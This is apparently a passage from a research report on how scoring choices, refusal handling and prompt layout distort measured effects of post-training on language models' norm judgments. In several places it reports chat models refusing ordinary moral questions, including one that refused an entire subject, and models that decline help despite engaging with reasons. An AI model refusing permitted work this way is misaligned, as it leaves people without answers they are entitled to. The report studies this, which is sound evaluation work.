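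OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B, scored 41 points higher than the original when scored by letter and 1.6 points lower when scored by whole answer. The 1.6-point difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. Both are base models, so a 41-point gap can arise without any post-training. If the later version had been a chat model, a researcher scoring by letter could have attributed the whole gap to alignment training.

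Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424's scores during training on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The model's letter score stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, while its whole-answer score was already above chance. Late in training, the letter score rose well past the whole-answer score, which levelled off. This suggests that a model learns to answer by letter separately from learning the subject matter, and can do so before post-training begins.

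However, whole-answer scoring limits how high a model can score. A model that scores each option without seeing the others cannot properly evaluate "none of the above", and its score drops further because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. On a set of difficult school science questions, Llama3-70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by whole answer. A small training effect under whole-answer scoring could therefore mean that post-training changed little, or that the scoring method cannot detect an improvement.

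Accuracy also depends on whether and how the score is divided by answer length. Averaged over the 15 models, whole-answer accuracy on Social IQa was 51.5% with the raw sum, 56.2% per token, 57.4% per character and 53.0% with a form of Holtzman and colleagues' correction. This six-point spread is about as large as many reported effects of post-training.

Because the two formats can disagree, OLMES tests each model with letters and with whole answers and keeps the higher score. This suits its purpose of comparing base models of very different strengths. Applied to a base model and its chat version, however, it could use whole answers for one and letters for the other. The difference in scores would then show how the models compare at their best, which is useful to know, but it would not isolate the effect of training under one protocol.

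### How the format changes the apparent effect of training

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models by letter and by whole answer on eight benchmarks. The models form 11 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families. Both models in a pair received the same plain prompts, without chat templates. These are some of their results without solved examples, with the base model's accuracy before the arrow and the post-trained model's after it:

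| | HellaSwag, letter | HellaSwag, whole answer | CommonsenseQA, letter | CommonsenseQA, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 25.2 → 86.3 | 81.0 → 80.7 | 70.8 → 82.2 | 47.2 → 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 → 44.9 | 78.5 → 77.2 | 70.8 → 75.9 | 45.9 → 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2 → 25.9 | 75.8 → 71.6 | 85.9 → 78.5 | 31.1 → 32.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.1 → 26.9 | 78.9 → 76.3 | 86.7 → 80.1 | 30.7 → 36.2 |

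Instruction tuning raises Mistral-Small-24B's HellaSwag score by 61.1 points when answers are scored by letter, but lowers it by 0.3 points when they are scored by whole answer. The base model's letter score is no better than guessing among four options. A lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because the same model scores 81% by whole answer, and a single solved example raises its letter score to 74.6%. Nearly all of the 61-point gain therefore reflects the ability to answer in the required form without an example.

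Scoring by letter sometimes favours the base model. On HellaSwag, letter scores fell after post-training in all five Qwen3 pairs, by between 3 and 11 points. They rose in five of the six Llama and Mistral pairs and stayed at chance in the other, the smallest Llama. Across all 11 pairs, post-training changed scores by between −10.9 and +61.1 points by letter, but only by between −5.9 and +2.6 points by whole answer.

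On CommonsenseQA, the answer format can determine whether instruction tuning appears to raise or lower a model's score. Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 points when scored by letter and gained 5.5 when scored by whole answer, and three of the other four Qwen3 pairs also moved in opposite directions under the two formats. Both comparisons use the same protocol for the two models in a pair, so neither is careless, but they measure different effects of the same training.

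Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between benchmarks to the kind of task. Averaged over all models, scoring by letter did better by 23 to 36 points on the five benchmarks that mostly ask questions, while scoring by whole answer did better by 7 to 36 points on the three that ask for a continuation or completion. Norm benchmarks contain both kinds of task. "Which of these is rude?" requires comparing the options, while a story that ends with one of two actions is closer to a continuation.

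Lee and colleagues tried choosing the format based on the question. They used grammatical rules to label each question by whether an option would complete it as a natural sentence, then trained a small classifier on these labels to pick the format. Average accuracy fell on eight of the nine benchmarks tested, by 17 points on one of them. A classifier trained on models' own results did much better, in some cases beating either format alone. But its inputs include the index of the answer. If this means the correct answer, the classifier could learn which format tends to succeed for that option, and its gains would overstate the model's ability.

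The ninth benchmark was Social IQa. Lee and colleagues report accuracies there as gains over the better of the two formats, so the better score can be found by subtraction. By that better score, the six Llama and Mistral pairs gained about 7 to 9 points from post-training, and the five Qwen3 pairs lost between 1.5 and 7. This is perhaps the most relevant result for norm tests, because each model is scored in its more favourable format and the effects still go in both directions. A failure to handle answer letters cannot easily explain the Llama and Mistral gains, since their base models could also be scored on whole answers. These scores come from plain prompts, and the chat models might score differently in their own templates.

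### First tokens and written replies

Letter scoring and whole-answer scoring both use probabilities, but a user of a chat model sees only text. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the most probable letter matches the choice in the model's reply. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 survey questions about public issues, presenting the options for each question in ten different orders. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain any mismatch.

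First-token scoring can disagree with the written answer because a chat model often writes something else before the letter. Suppose that a model begins its reply with "Sure" 97% of the time, with "C" 1.2% and with "A" 0.8%. First-token scoring ignores "Sure" and records C, based on the 2% of cases in which the reply would begin with one of these letters. But the model writes "Sure! The answer is" first, and after those words A may be the most probable letter.

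On the survey questions, the mismatch was as high as 66.2% for Llama2-7b-Chat and fell with size to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refusals caused part of it, but a considerable part remained without them. Asking the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most models without removing it. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, Wang and colleagues found the following percentages:

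| Chat model | Mismatch | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Llama2-7b-Chat gave different answers to more than half the questions under the two methods, yet its accuracy differed by only six points. Many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, or have offset each other in the average. So a norm study that reports only average accuracy could appear robust to the scoring method even when the model's individual verdicts depend on it.

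The follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), added Gemma-7b-Instruct, whose MMLU accuracy was 50.8% when scored by its written answers and 30.2% when scored by first-token probabilities. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token, and Llama 2 began with a space token. Using probabilities from the second or third token instead made the probability-based answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

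To measure stability, Wang and colleagues introduced typing errors and swapped letters or words in the questions, then calculated the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. With letter typos, Gemma's entropy was 0.60 by first token and 0.40 by text, and Llama2-13b-Chat's was 0.53 and 0.33. For Mistral-7b, which usually starts its reply with the answer letter, it was 0.32 and 0.34. Text answers were therefore more stable only for the models whose replies often disagreed with their first tokens. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but for Gemma and both Llama models the text answers were also more accurate.

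Scoring by text introduces its own errors, because the model's choice has to be extracted from its reply. On sample replies to the survey questions, the first paper's string matching classified 55% correctly, compared with 99% for a language model trained on a thousand hand-labelled replies. A simpler procedure, such as Yuan and colleagues' search for "answer is", might introduce similar errors. Even trained classifiers don't give exact results. For Llama2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the first paper reports 41.0% by text and the follow-up reports 43.1%, although their first-token figures are identical.

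Neither paper tests base models, which limits what they can show about comparisons between base and chat models. The follow-up argues that ranking the options by probability was appropriate for base models such as GPT-3, whose completions are hard to interpret, but is less appropriate for chat models, which can state a choice. Each recommendation is reasonable on its own, but following both means scoring base models by probability and chat models by what they write, and that comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

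### Why researchers give opposite advice

Hu and Levy favour probabilities over prompted judgments, which is nearly the opposite of Wang and colleagues' advice. Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for both base and chat models in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility in Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They used pairs of sentences such as "the actor won the award" and "the actor won the battle", and found that comparing the sentences' log-probabilities was more reliable than asking the model which was plausible. Instruction tuning mostly left the log-probability measure unchanged, but sometimes made it worse.

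Much of the disagreement arises because "probability" refers to different measurements. Hu and Levy measured the probability of the sentence in question, with no instruction and no list of options. Wang and colleagues measured the probability of an answer letter after a multiple-choice prompt. This first-token scoring is also a form of prompting, because the model has to understand the instruction and the list, but the tester stops it before it has finished replying. One can accept both findings and conclude that first-token scoring of a chat model is often the worst choice.

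The tasks also differ in how well probability measures what they test. Whether a sentence is grammatical or plausible directly affects the probability a model assigns it, because people mostly write grammatical and plausible sentences. For a question about law or chemistry, there may be no pair of sentences whose probabilities isolate the relevant knowledge. Norms fall between these cases. Mohammadi and colleagues could compare the probabilities of "ethical" and "unethical" at the end of a statement. But the probability of a description of an action reflects how likely people are to describe it, which is a poor guide to whether they approve, since people often write about things precisely because they are wrong.

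Weak models and base models gain most from a test that only requires them to continue text. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow from developmental psychology the idea that a child may fail a test because it requires something besides the ability being tested. They found that more demanding test methods lowered scores in analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar. Scores fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

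The same reasoning probably applies to post-training. A chat model has practised following instructions and stating answers, so those demands lower its score less than they lower its base model's. On a demanding test, the measured effect of training then includes the benefit of this practice. For Mistral-Small-24B, that benefit accounted for nearly all of the measured effect.

The least demanding test is not always the fairest. Whole-answer scoring demands little of models, but it gives strong ones little opportunity to show what they can do. Post-training may also change the probabilities of phrases without changing any judgment. For example, a chat model that has learned to write "I'd suggest talking to your friend" may give "Own up" a lower probability than its base model does, even if its judgment that Leo should tell the truth is just as strong. Its whole-answer score would then fall,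 although its written answers would stay the same.

An improvement in written answers alone is weak evidence that post-training taught a model something about norms. The claim is more credible if the model also improves on a test where neither model has to follow an instruction or answer with a letter. If the gain appears only in written answers, the simpler explanation is that the model got better at reporting what it already knew, although whole-answer scoring has a low ceiling and could miss some learning.

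### Sampling and sharper distributions

A tester who scores written answers must also choose between greedy decoding and sampling. In sampling, a temperature setting *T* changes the probabilities *p* before the draw, dividing the result by its total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new probability of option *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely option, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

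The setting affects base and chat models differently because post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer replies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* studies this narrowing in Olmo 3. One reason for it is the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards preferred replies and penalises departures from the earlier model. The ideal result multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the reward favours a reply that already has 60% against a single alternative at 40%, a reward advantage of about 2.5β moves the split to 95% and 5%.

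Sharpening alone can look like an improvement in judgment. Imagine a norm test with two options per question, and a base and a chat model that prefer the same option on every question, the right one in 80% of cases. The base model gives its preferred option 60% and the chat model 95%. Assume also that every reply is readable. Their expected scores are then:

| | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
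|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| One sample, temperature 1 | 56 | 77 | +21 |
| One sample, temperature 0.5 | 62 | 80 | +18 |
| Majority of 5 samples, temperature 1 | 61 | 80 | +19 |
| Majority of 25 samples, temperature 1 | 71 | 80 | +9 |

For one sample at temperature 1, the base model's score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. The second term counts the times the model gives the answer it doesn't prefer and that answer is right. As the number of samples grows, the majority answer matches the model's preference more often, and with enough samples the difference disappears. Averaging the accuracy of the individual samples only gives a more precise estimate of 56%.

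The 21-point difference means that a user who asks once is more likely to get a wrong answer from the base model than from the instruction-tuned one. It does not show that the two models give the highest probability to different answers. Using the same temperature for both models does not remove the problem, because one model's distribution is sharper than the other's. For short fixed answers, comparing the options' probabilities directly shows whether post-training changed which option is most probable or only the size of its lead. For longer replies, a tester can report greedy answers alongside samples at more than one temperature, using the same number of samples for both models.

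## Refusals and unreadable answers

A tester who scores written answers must decide how to handle replies that yield no choice. In a refusal, the model declines to answer. In an unreadable answer, the model does not refuse, but the scoring procedure cannot extract a choice. Chat models are more prone to refuse and base models to ramble, so a rule that looks neutral can penalize one model far more than the other.

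### A chat model that refused a whole subject

Of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the closest to a norm test is moral scenarios, where each question describes two actions and asks which of them are clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in this subject, so its score by text was zero. Its first-token score was far higher, because that method records a letter even if the model never writes one. The reverse was true over MMLU as a whole, where the model scored higher by text.

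The gap does not show that the model knew the answers, because guessing among four options would give a first-token score of about 25%, far above zero. A base model that named letters at random would likewise have beaten Llama2-7b-Chat by about 25 points when both were scored by text.

The same model also refused 51.4% of the survey questions about public issues, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused fewer than 10%. Five of the six chat models, all except Llama2-7b-Chat, refused most often when the prompt only asked them to select an option, without requiring a letter or showing a format. Refusal rates therefore depend on the protocol as well as on post-training.

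### Turning replies into choices

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave a survey called MoralChoice to 28 models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. The survey has 687 scenarios in which one of two actions is clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of running him over, and 680 in which neither action is clearly better, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. The models answered each scenario several times, in three question forms and with the actions in both orders.

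Scherrer and colleagues mapped replies to actions by looking first for an exact match with the requested answer, then for common variants from early trials, and finally for matching word stems, so that "waiting" would count as "wait". They dropped replies that matched nothing. If a model gave no valid reply to a scenario in one question form, they assigned each action a probability of 0.5 for that form.

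Under this rule, a model that often fails to answer can appear either completely certain or completely undecided. If nine of ten replies are invalid and the tenth is to wait, the model appears 100% certain. If the tenth is invalid too, the model appears completely undecided. On the ambiguous scenarios, where Scherrer and colleagues expected uncertainty, a model with no valid replies would therefore appear genuinely uncertain. In practice, around 1% or less of most models' answers were invalid, so the rule probably had little effect on the main results.

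Refusals were harder to recognise. Some models had replied that they could not make moral decisions, so Scherrer and colleagues added a header telling them not to start with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". On the clear scenarios, smaller models often copied "I cannot" from the header and continued with random text, which the researchers did not count as refusing. The only model they describe as refusing these scenarios was Google's PaLM 2, which returned an empty reply to about 1% of the queries.

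On the ambiguous scenarios, however, they report relatively high refusal rates for three of the smaller models. Most of these refusals were just "I cannot", while those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2 usually referred to the scenario. Some of the small models' answers may therefore be the same echo of the header, counted here as refusals.

Searching for set phrases can also misclassify genuine answers as refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals on tasks that include judging politeness and offensiveness, uses a list of openings that mark a reply as a refusal, including "sorry", "I can't", "no," and "it is not ethical". But "No, that would be rude" is an answer when the question is whether some behaviour is acceptable. A tester who applied this list to such questions would remove disapproving answers and keep approving ones, which would make a model look more permissive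 than it is.

A language model can classify replies that fixed rules cannot. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 chat models on 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. They matched replies by rule first, then had a language model classify those that looked like refusals or invalid answers. Of the 22 models, 19 typically preferred the action that keeps the moral rule, and newer releases from most developers showed a stronger preference for it. Scherrer and colleagues had found more uncertainty in the models of 2023. Setting missing answers to 0.5 would contribute to such a contrast, but most of the older models gave too few invalid answers for this to explain much of it.

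### Training on norms that lowers a norm score

Post-training usually makes replies easier to score, but it can also make them harder to score. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which was already a chat model, on 1,290 scenarios with open-ended replies. Another language model had written these replies with the relevant cultural norm in view.

Zhang and colleagues then tested both versions on the 2,315 social studies questions in Social, a benchmark Yuan and colleagues built from school exercises. The untuned model scored 94.0% and the tuned one 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to errors in the multiple-choice format. The tuned model had learned to write advice, but on this test it had to name an option within 32 tokens.

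The same training helped on open-ended questions. On SafeWorld, where a good answer depends on local norms, the share of replies that reflected the relevant norm rose from 52.4% to 58.8%. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice score would conclude that training on cultural norms had damaged the model's knowledge of them.

Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's own parser, whose fallback can still give an unreadable answer a point by luck. If the fallback does no better than guessing, which gives 32.2% on these questions, and the tuned model would otherwise have kept its accuracy of 94.0%, each unreadable answer loses 0.618 of a point on average. About 17% of the replies would then have to be unreadable to explain the whole drop of 10.5 percentage points.

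### Refusals in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models seem to have largely stopped refusing moral questions wholesale, but some still refuse particular topics. The most detailed counts come from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which studied how the form of a question biases the answer. It put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. Of the 1,353,104 trials, 4.30% were flagged as refusals.

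The vast majority of these flags were on two dilemmas about a vet. If the trials were split evenly among the 20 dilemmas, the models refused up to about 43% of the trials on those two and very few on the other 18. The average of 4.30% is therefore a poor estimate of the refusal rate on almost any single dilemma.

Refusals also varied with the model's settings and the date of data collection. With its thinking mode off or at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the vet dilemmas on a scale. When Huang gave it a fixed budget of 8,000 thinking tokens, it refused none of the 480. Longer deliberation is very unlikely to be the reason, because this configuration typically used about seven of those tokens across the study. Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing the vet dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. Huang classifies the vet refusals as provider refusals,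 so some may come from filters around the model rather than from post-training.

A refusal flag can also be wrong. In 118 of its 121 flagged replies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the dilemma but declined to give a number. Most of these replies concerned assisted suicide. Huang treats them as failures to follow the format, and this report counts them as unreadable answers. When models could state a decision in their own words, two separate judge models could identify a choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies.

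Accuracy on ordinary norm questions also puts an upper limit on the refusal rate. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.3% on the social studies questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Even if the parser's fallback guessed right on a third of the missing answers, the model can have refused or garbled only about 1% of the questions. These questions are easy, though, and Huang's dilemmas are much graver than everyday etiquette. Few direct counts of refusals exist for the wide range of questions between the two, so a tester should still measure refusals there instead of assuming that they have disappeared.

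### Four treatments of a missing answer

Testers can count a missing answer as an error, drop the item, force the model to choose, or report missing answers as a separate outcome. An invented test of 1,000 questions with two options each shows how much this matters. The base model gets 700 right and 250 wrong, and 50 of its answers are unreadable. The chat model gets 720 right and 80 wrong and refuses 200. For the forced choices, assume that both models do no better than guessing on the missing items. In percentages:

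| Treatment | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 70.0 | 72.0 | +2.0 |
| Drop | 73.7 | 90.0 | +16.3 |
| Force a choice | 72.5 | 82.0 | +9.5 |
| Report separately | 70.0 right, 25.0 wrong, 5.0 unreadable | 72.0 right, 8.0 wrong, 20.0 refused | +2.0 right, −17.0 wrong |

Counting missing answers as errors shows how often a user would get the right answer. Dropping them shows how often the model is right when it answers. Forcing a choice is meant to show what the model would say if it had to answer. All three give one number per model, which is convenient for ranking but doesn't show whether the chat model judges better or only answers less often. The last row keeps that information, and readers can calculate the first two scores from it.

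The difference can also be bounded without any assumption about the missing answers. The base model's score is 70.0% if all 50 unreadable answers would have been wrong, and 75.0% if all would have been right. By the same reasoning, the chat model's score is between 72.0% and 92.0%. The smallest possible difference is 72.0 − 75.0, or −3 points, and the largest is 92.0 − 70.0, or +22 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small loss to a very large gain from post-training.

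The range is 25 points wide because 5% of the base model's answers and 20% of the instruction-tuned model's are missing. Its lower end is the gain with missing answers counted as errors, minus the base model's missing share. A gain counted this way stays positive under every treatment of missing answers only if it exceeds that share. Here the gain is 2 points and the share is 5, so the lower end is −3. If each model leaves at most 1% of the questions unanswered, the range is at most two points wide and the choice of treatment hardly matters.

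### Why dropping refusals biases the comparison

Dropping refused items is harmless only if the model would have been as accurate on them as on the rest. Let *r* be the share of items without an answer, *a* the accuracy on the answered items and *b* the accuracy the model would have had on the others. The accuracy on the full test would be (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*, so

score after dropping − score on the full test = *r* × (*a* − *b*)

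In the invented case, suppose both models would have got half of their missing items right. Dropping those items raises the chat model's score by 0.2 × (90 − 50), or 8 points, and the base model's by 0.05 × (73.7 − 50), or about 1 point. This bias accounts for nearly 7 points of the apparent 16.3-point gain.

Refusals are unlikely to be a random sample of the questions. Llama2-7b-Chat refused an entire subject, and the refusals in Huang's study cluster on two dilemmas. If chat models tend to refuse contested or distressing questions, and would also get those wrong more often, *b* is lower than *a* and dropping refusals makes the model look better than it is. A chat model might instead refuse questions about violence whose answers are obvious, and dropping those would make it look worse.

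Dropping refusals and unreadable answers also means that the two models are scored on different questions, as could happen with the valid responses that Borah and colleagues counted. Suppose the 200 questions the chat model refused were hard for the base model, which got 90 right and 100 wrong and gave unreadable answers to the other 10. On the 760 questions that both models answered, the base model got 610 right, or 80.3%. If the chat model scores 90% on the same 760, the difference is 9.7 points instead of 16.3.

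Scoring both models only on the items that both answered removes this mismatch. Huang similarly left the two vet dilemmas out of the main analysis for every model. However, the result then no longer covers the topics on which a model refuses, and on a norm test those may be the topics where post-training had the most effect.

### Whether a refusal is itself a moral response

A refusal should arguably count as data about norms, not as a missing value. People sometimes have good reasons for declining to pass judgment, and developers train chat models to refuse some requests because fulfilling them would be wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, gives this view some support. In that study, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason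 in 92% of its refusals, which leaves little to interpret.

Even a refusal with a moral explanation may reveal little about the model's judgment. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons that undermined the rule but still declined to help. Pattison and Manuali conclude that refusing is decoupled from the capacity to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

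Both studies concern requests for help, whereas norm benchmarks test opinions about someone's conduct. It may be wrong to help someone break a rule, but it is not wrong to say that running a blender at five in the morning is rude. On a question with a clear answer, a refusal is best understood as a fault in the assistant, and it is little evidence of whether the assistant could have answered correctly. On a real dilemma, declining to choose may be a reasonable response, but an answer key with two options doesn't allow for it. Neither case justifies scoring refusals as right or wrong, which is the strongest argument for reporting them separately.

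Reporting refusals separately still requires deciding which replies are refusals. In Huang's free-text experiment, all 159 disagreements between the two judge models were about whether a reply contained a clear choice, never about which choice it made. The measured share of missing answers therefore has some error, so a tester should check a sample by hand.

### What a forced choice measures

Forcing an answer avoids missing data, but the result may measure compliance with the format. Scherrer and colleagues' header explicitly forbade certain refusals, while option-letter scoring forces an answer implicitly. A chat model that picks B on an ambiguous scenario may prefer B, or it may have no preference and be following the instruction to give a letter.

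Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used questions with no correct option to test this kind of compliance. A typical item asked for the sum of 0 and 0, offered 1 and 4, and told the model to answer only with A or B. They gave credit for objecting or writing the correct sum. With no hint that the options might be wrong, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B earned credit on 99% of the sums and its post-trained version on 16%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 80% and 39%.

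The pattern was not uniform, as DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning and then reached 100% after preference training. The base models' high scores may also be partly due to the scoring rule, which gives credit for a correct sum even if the model ignores the instruction and simply completes the sum. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a norm test, an instruction to choose one of the options may work on one model and not on the other. The chat model may give a letter for questions it would otherwise refuse, while the base model continues with likely text. The forced scores then differ partly because only one model followed the instruction. To reduce this problem, a tester can first let both models answer freely, record refusals and unreadable answers, and then force a choice only on the unanswered items. If the forced choices are no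 better than guessing, they add noise to the score. If they are clearly better, the model could tell the options apart on questions it had not answered.

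## Changing the wording, layout and chat template

Two testers can use the same questions, scoring rule and treatment of refusals but still format their prompts differently. For example, one may write "Answer:" and the other "ANSWER:", or one may use the chat template and the other plain text. These choices don't change the content of a question, but they can change scores by more than many reported effects of post-training, and they may affect a base model and its chat version by different amounts.

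### Equivalent layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar of prompt layouts. Each part of a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar allows changes to the separators, spacing, label capitalization and list numbering. Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same labels in the same arrangement. The instruction and the solved examples stay the same across layouts.

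Their program, FormatSpread, samples equivalent layouts for a task and estimates the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so the program works in small batches. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst, favouring the layouts that seem most likely to be the best or the worst.

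Sclar and colleagues tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2 and Falcon models from 2023. The median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 accuracy points, and the spread exceeded 70 points on several tasks. On a task that involves identifying the kind of stereotype in a passage, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Testing only ten layouts understates the full range. With 320 layouts and one solved example, the median spread for LLaMA-2-70B was 17.1 points.

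Changing the layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

The experiment included one base model and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Large spreads remained after instruction tuning. But for measuring a training effect, the size of each model's spread matters less than whether both models do well with the same layouts, because shared effects cancel out. Let σ be the standard deviation of each model's score across layouts and ρ the correlation between the two models' scores. When both models always get the same layout, the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of

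σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a spread of 7.5 points over ten layouts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. If two models share a layout and their scores across layouts have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. With a correlation of 0.2, this rises to 3.0 points, close to the 3.4 points that would result from choosing each model's layout separately. Sclar and colleagues found that layouts' scores correlated only weakly between models. If that also holds for base–chat pairs, a three-point gain under one shared layout could easily be due to the layout.

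### Two moral judgments in one question

Moral scenarios, the MMLU subject that Llama2-7b-Chat refused altogether, shows how the format of a question can matter on a norm test. Each question asks in which of two scenes the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. In one example, the narrator first wears a fake moustache to a costume party, then waters a neighbour's lawn every week because the neighbour has paid for it. The options are pairs of verdicts, such as "Wrong, Not wrong":

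A. "Wrong" for both scenes  
B. "Wrong" for the first scene only  
C. "Wrong" for the second scene only  
D. "Not wrong" for both scenes

Neither act is wrong, so the answer is D. To answer correctly, a model has to judge both scenes, put the two judgments in order and find the letter for that combination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists scores on 895 of these questions for 77 open models, mostly from the time of Llama 2 or earlier. The best model scored 63.1%, and 45 scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

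In 2023, Corey Morris split each question in two, so that a model judged one scene at a time and answered yes or no. Accuracy was 37% better than on the original questions. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on single scenes but 25% on pairs, and a model has to judge both scenes correctly to get a pair right. If it judges each scene correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *p*² of the pairs right. At *p* = 73% that is 53%, and 73 is 37% more than 53. If Morris's figure is a relative gain, the need to be right twice could explain all of it. If it is a gain of 37 percentage points, this explanation fails, because *p* − *p*² is never more than 25 points.

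Morris also kept the two scenes together but replaced the four options with short statements about each scene. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as on single scenes, and Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned Llama, recovered 63% of its loss. He concludes that the answer format caused most of the gap. This is more direct evidence, though it comes from only two models. It is also weaker if Morris scored the statements separately instead of requiring both to be right, because the new format would then have removed both the awkward options and the need to be right twice.

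The format also changed how models compared with each other. Among models with 13 billion parameters, scores on the original questions had a slight negative correlation with scores on single scenes. According to Morris, a small model that did well on the original questions was fine-tuned on data rich in worked reasoning, but it was no better than the others on single scenes. On the original test, such fine-tuning would seem to improve moral judgment, when it may have improved only the ability to combine two verdicts.

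The problem persisted in models released after 2023. In a later comment, Morris reports a large gap between the two formats in Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. The gap was mostly gone in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a moderate one returned when he turned off the model's reasoning. These are all chat models, so the results do not show how much the format would contribute to a difference between a base model and its chat version.

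### Blaming the scoring instead of the model

Some of this apparent sensitivity may come from how testers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven chat models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording and the requested form of answer. They first scored the answers by the usual rules, which compare the options' log-probabilities on multiple-choice tests and match text on most of the others. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written reply meant the same as the correct answer.

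On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when log-probabilities decided the answer. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to half a point when the language-model judge read the replies. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Stable rankings do not require a language-model judge, since rules that recognise equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable on a mathematics benchmark.

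Some sensitivity remained even with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.50. Human annotators also checked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the replies to the 12 templates were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was correct.

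Sclar and colleagues' experiments support part of Hua and colleagues' argument. Changing one layout detail moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when Sclar and colleagues matched the start of the model's reply to the correct answer, but in only 11% when they compared the options' probabilities. Rigid matching therefore made models look more sensitive to layout. Misread replies cannot explain the 11%, because comparing probabilities involves no reply, but Hua and colleagues could attribute those cases to a mismatch between the models' probabilities and the answers the models would write.

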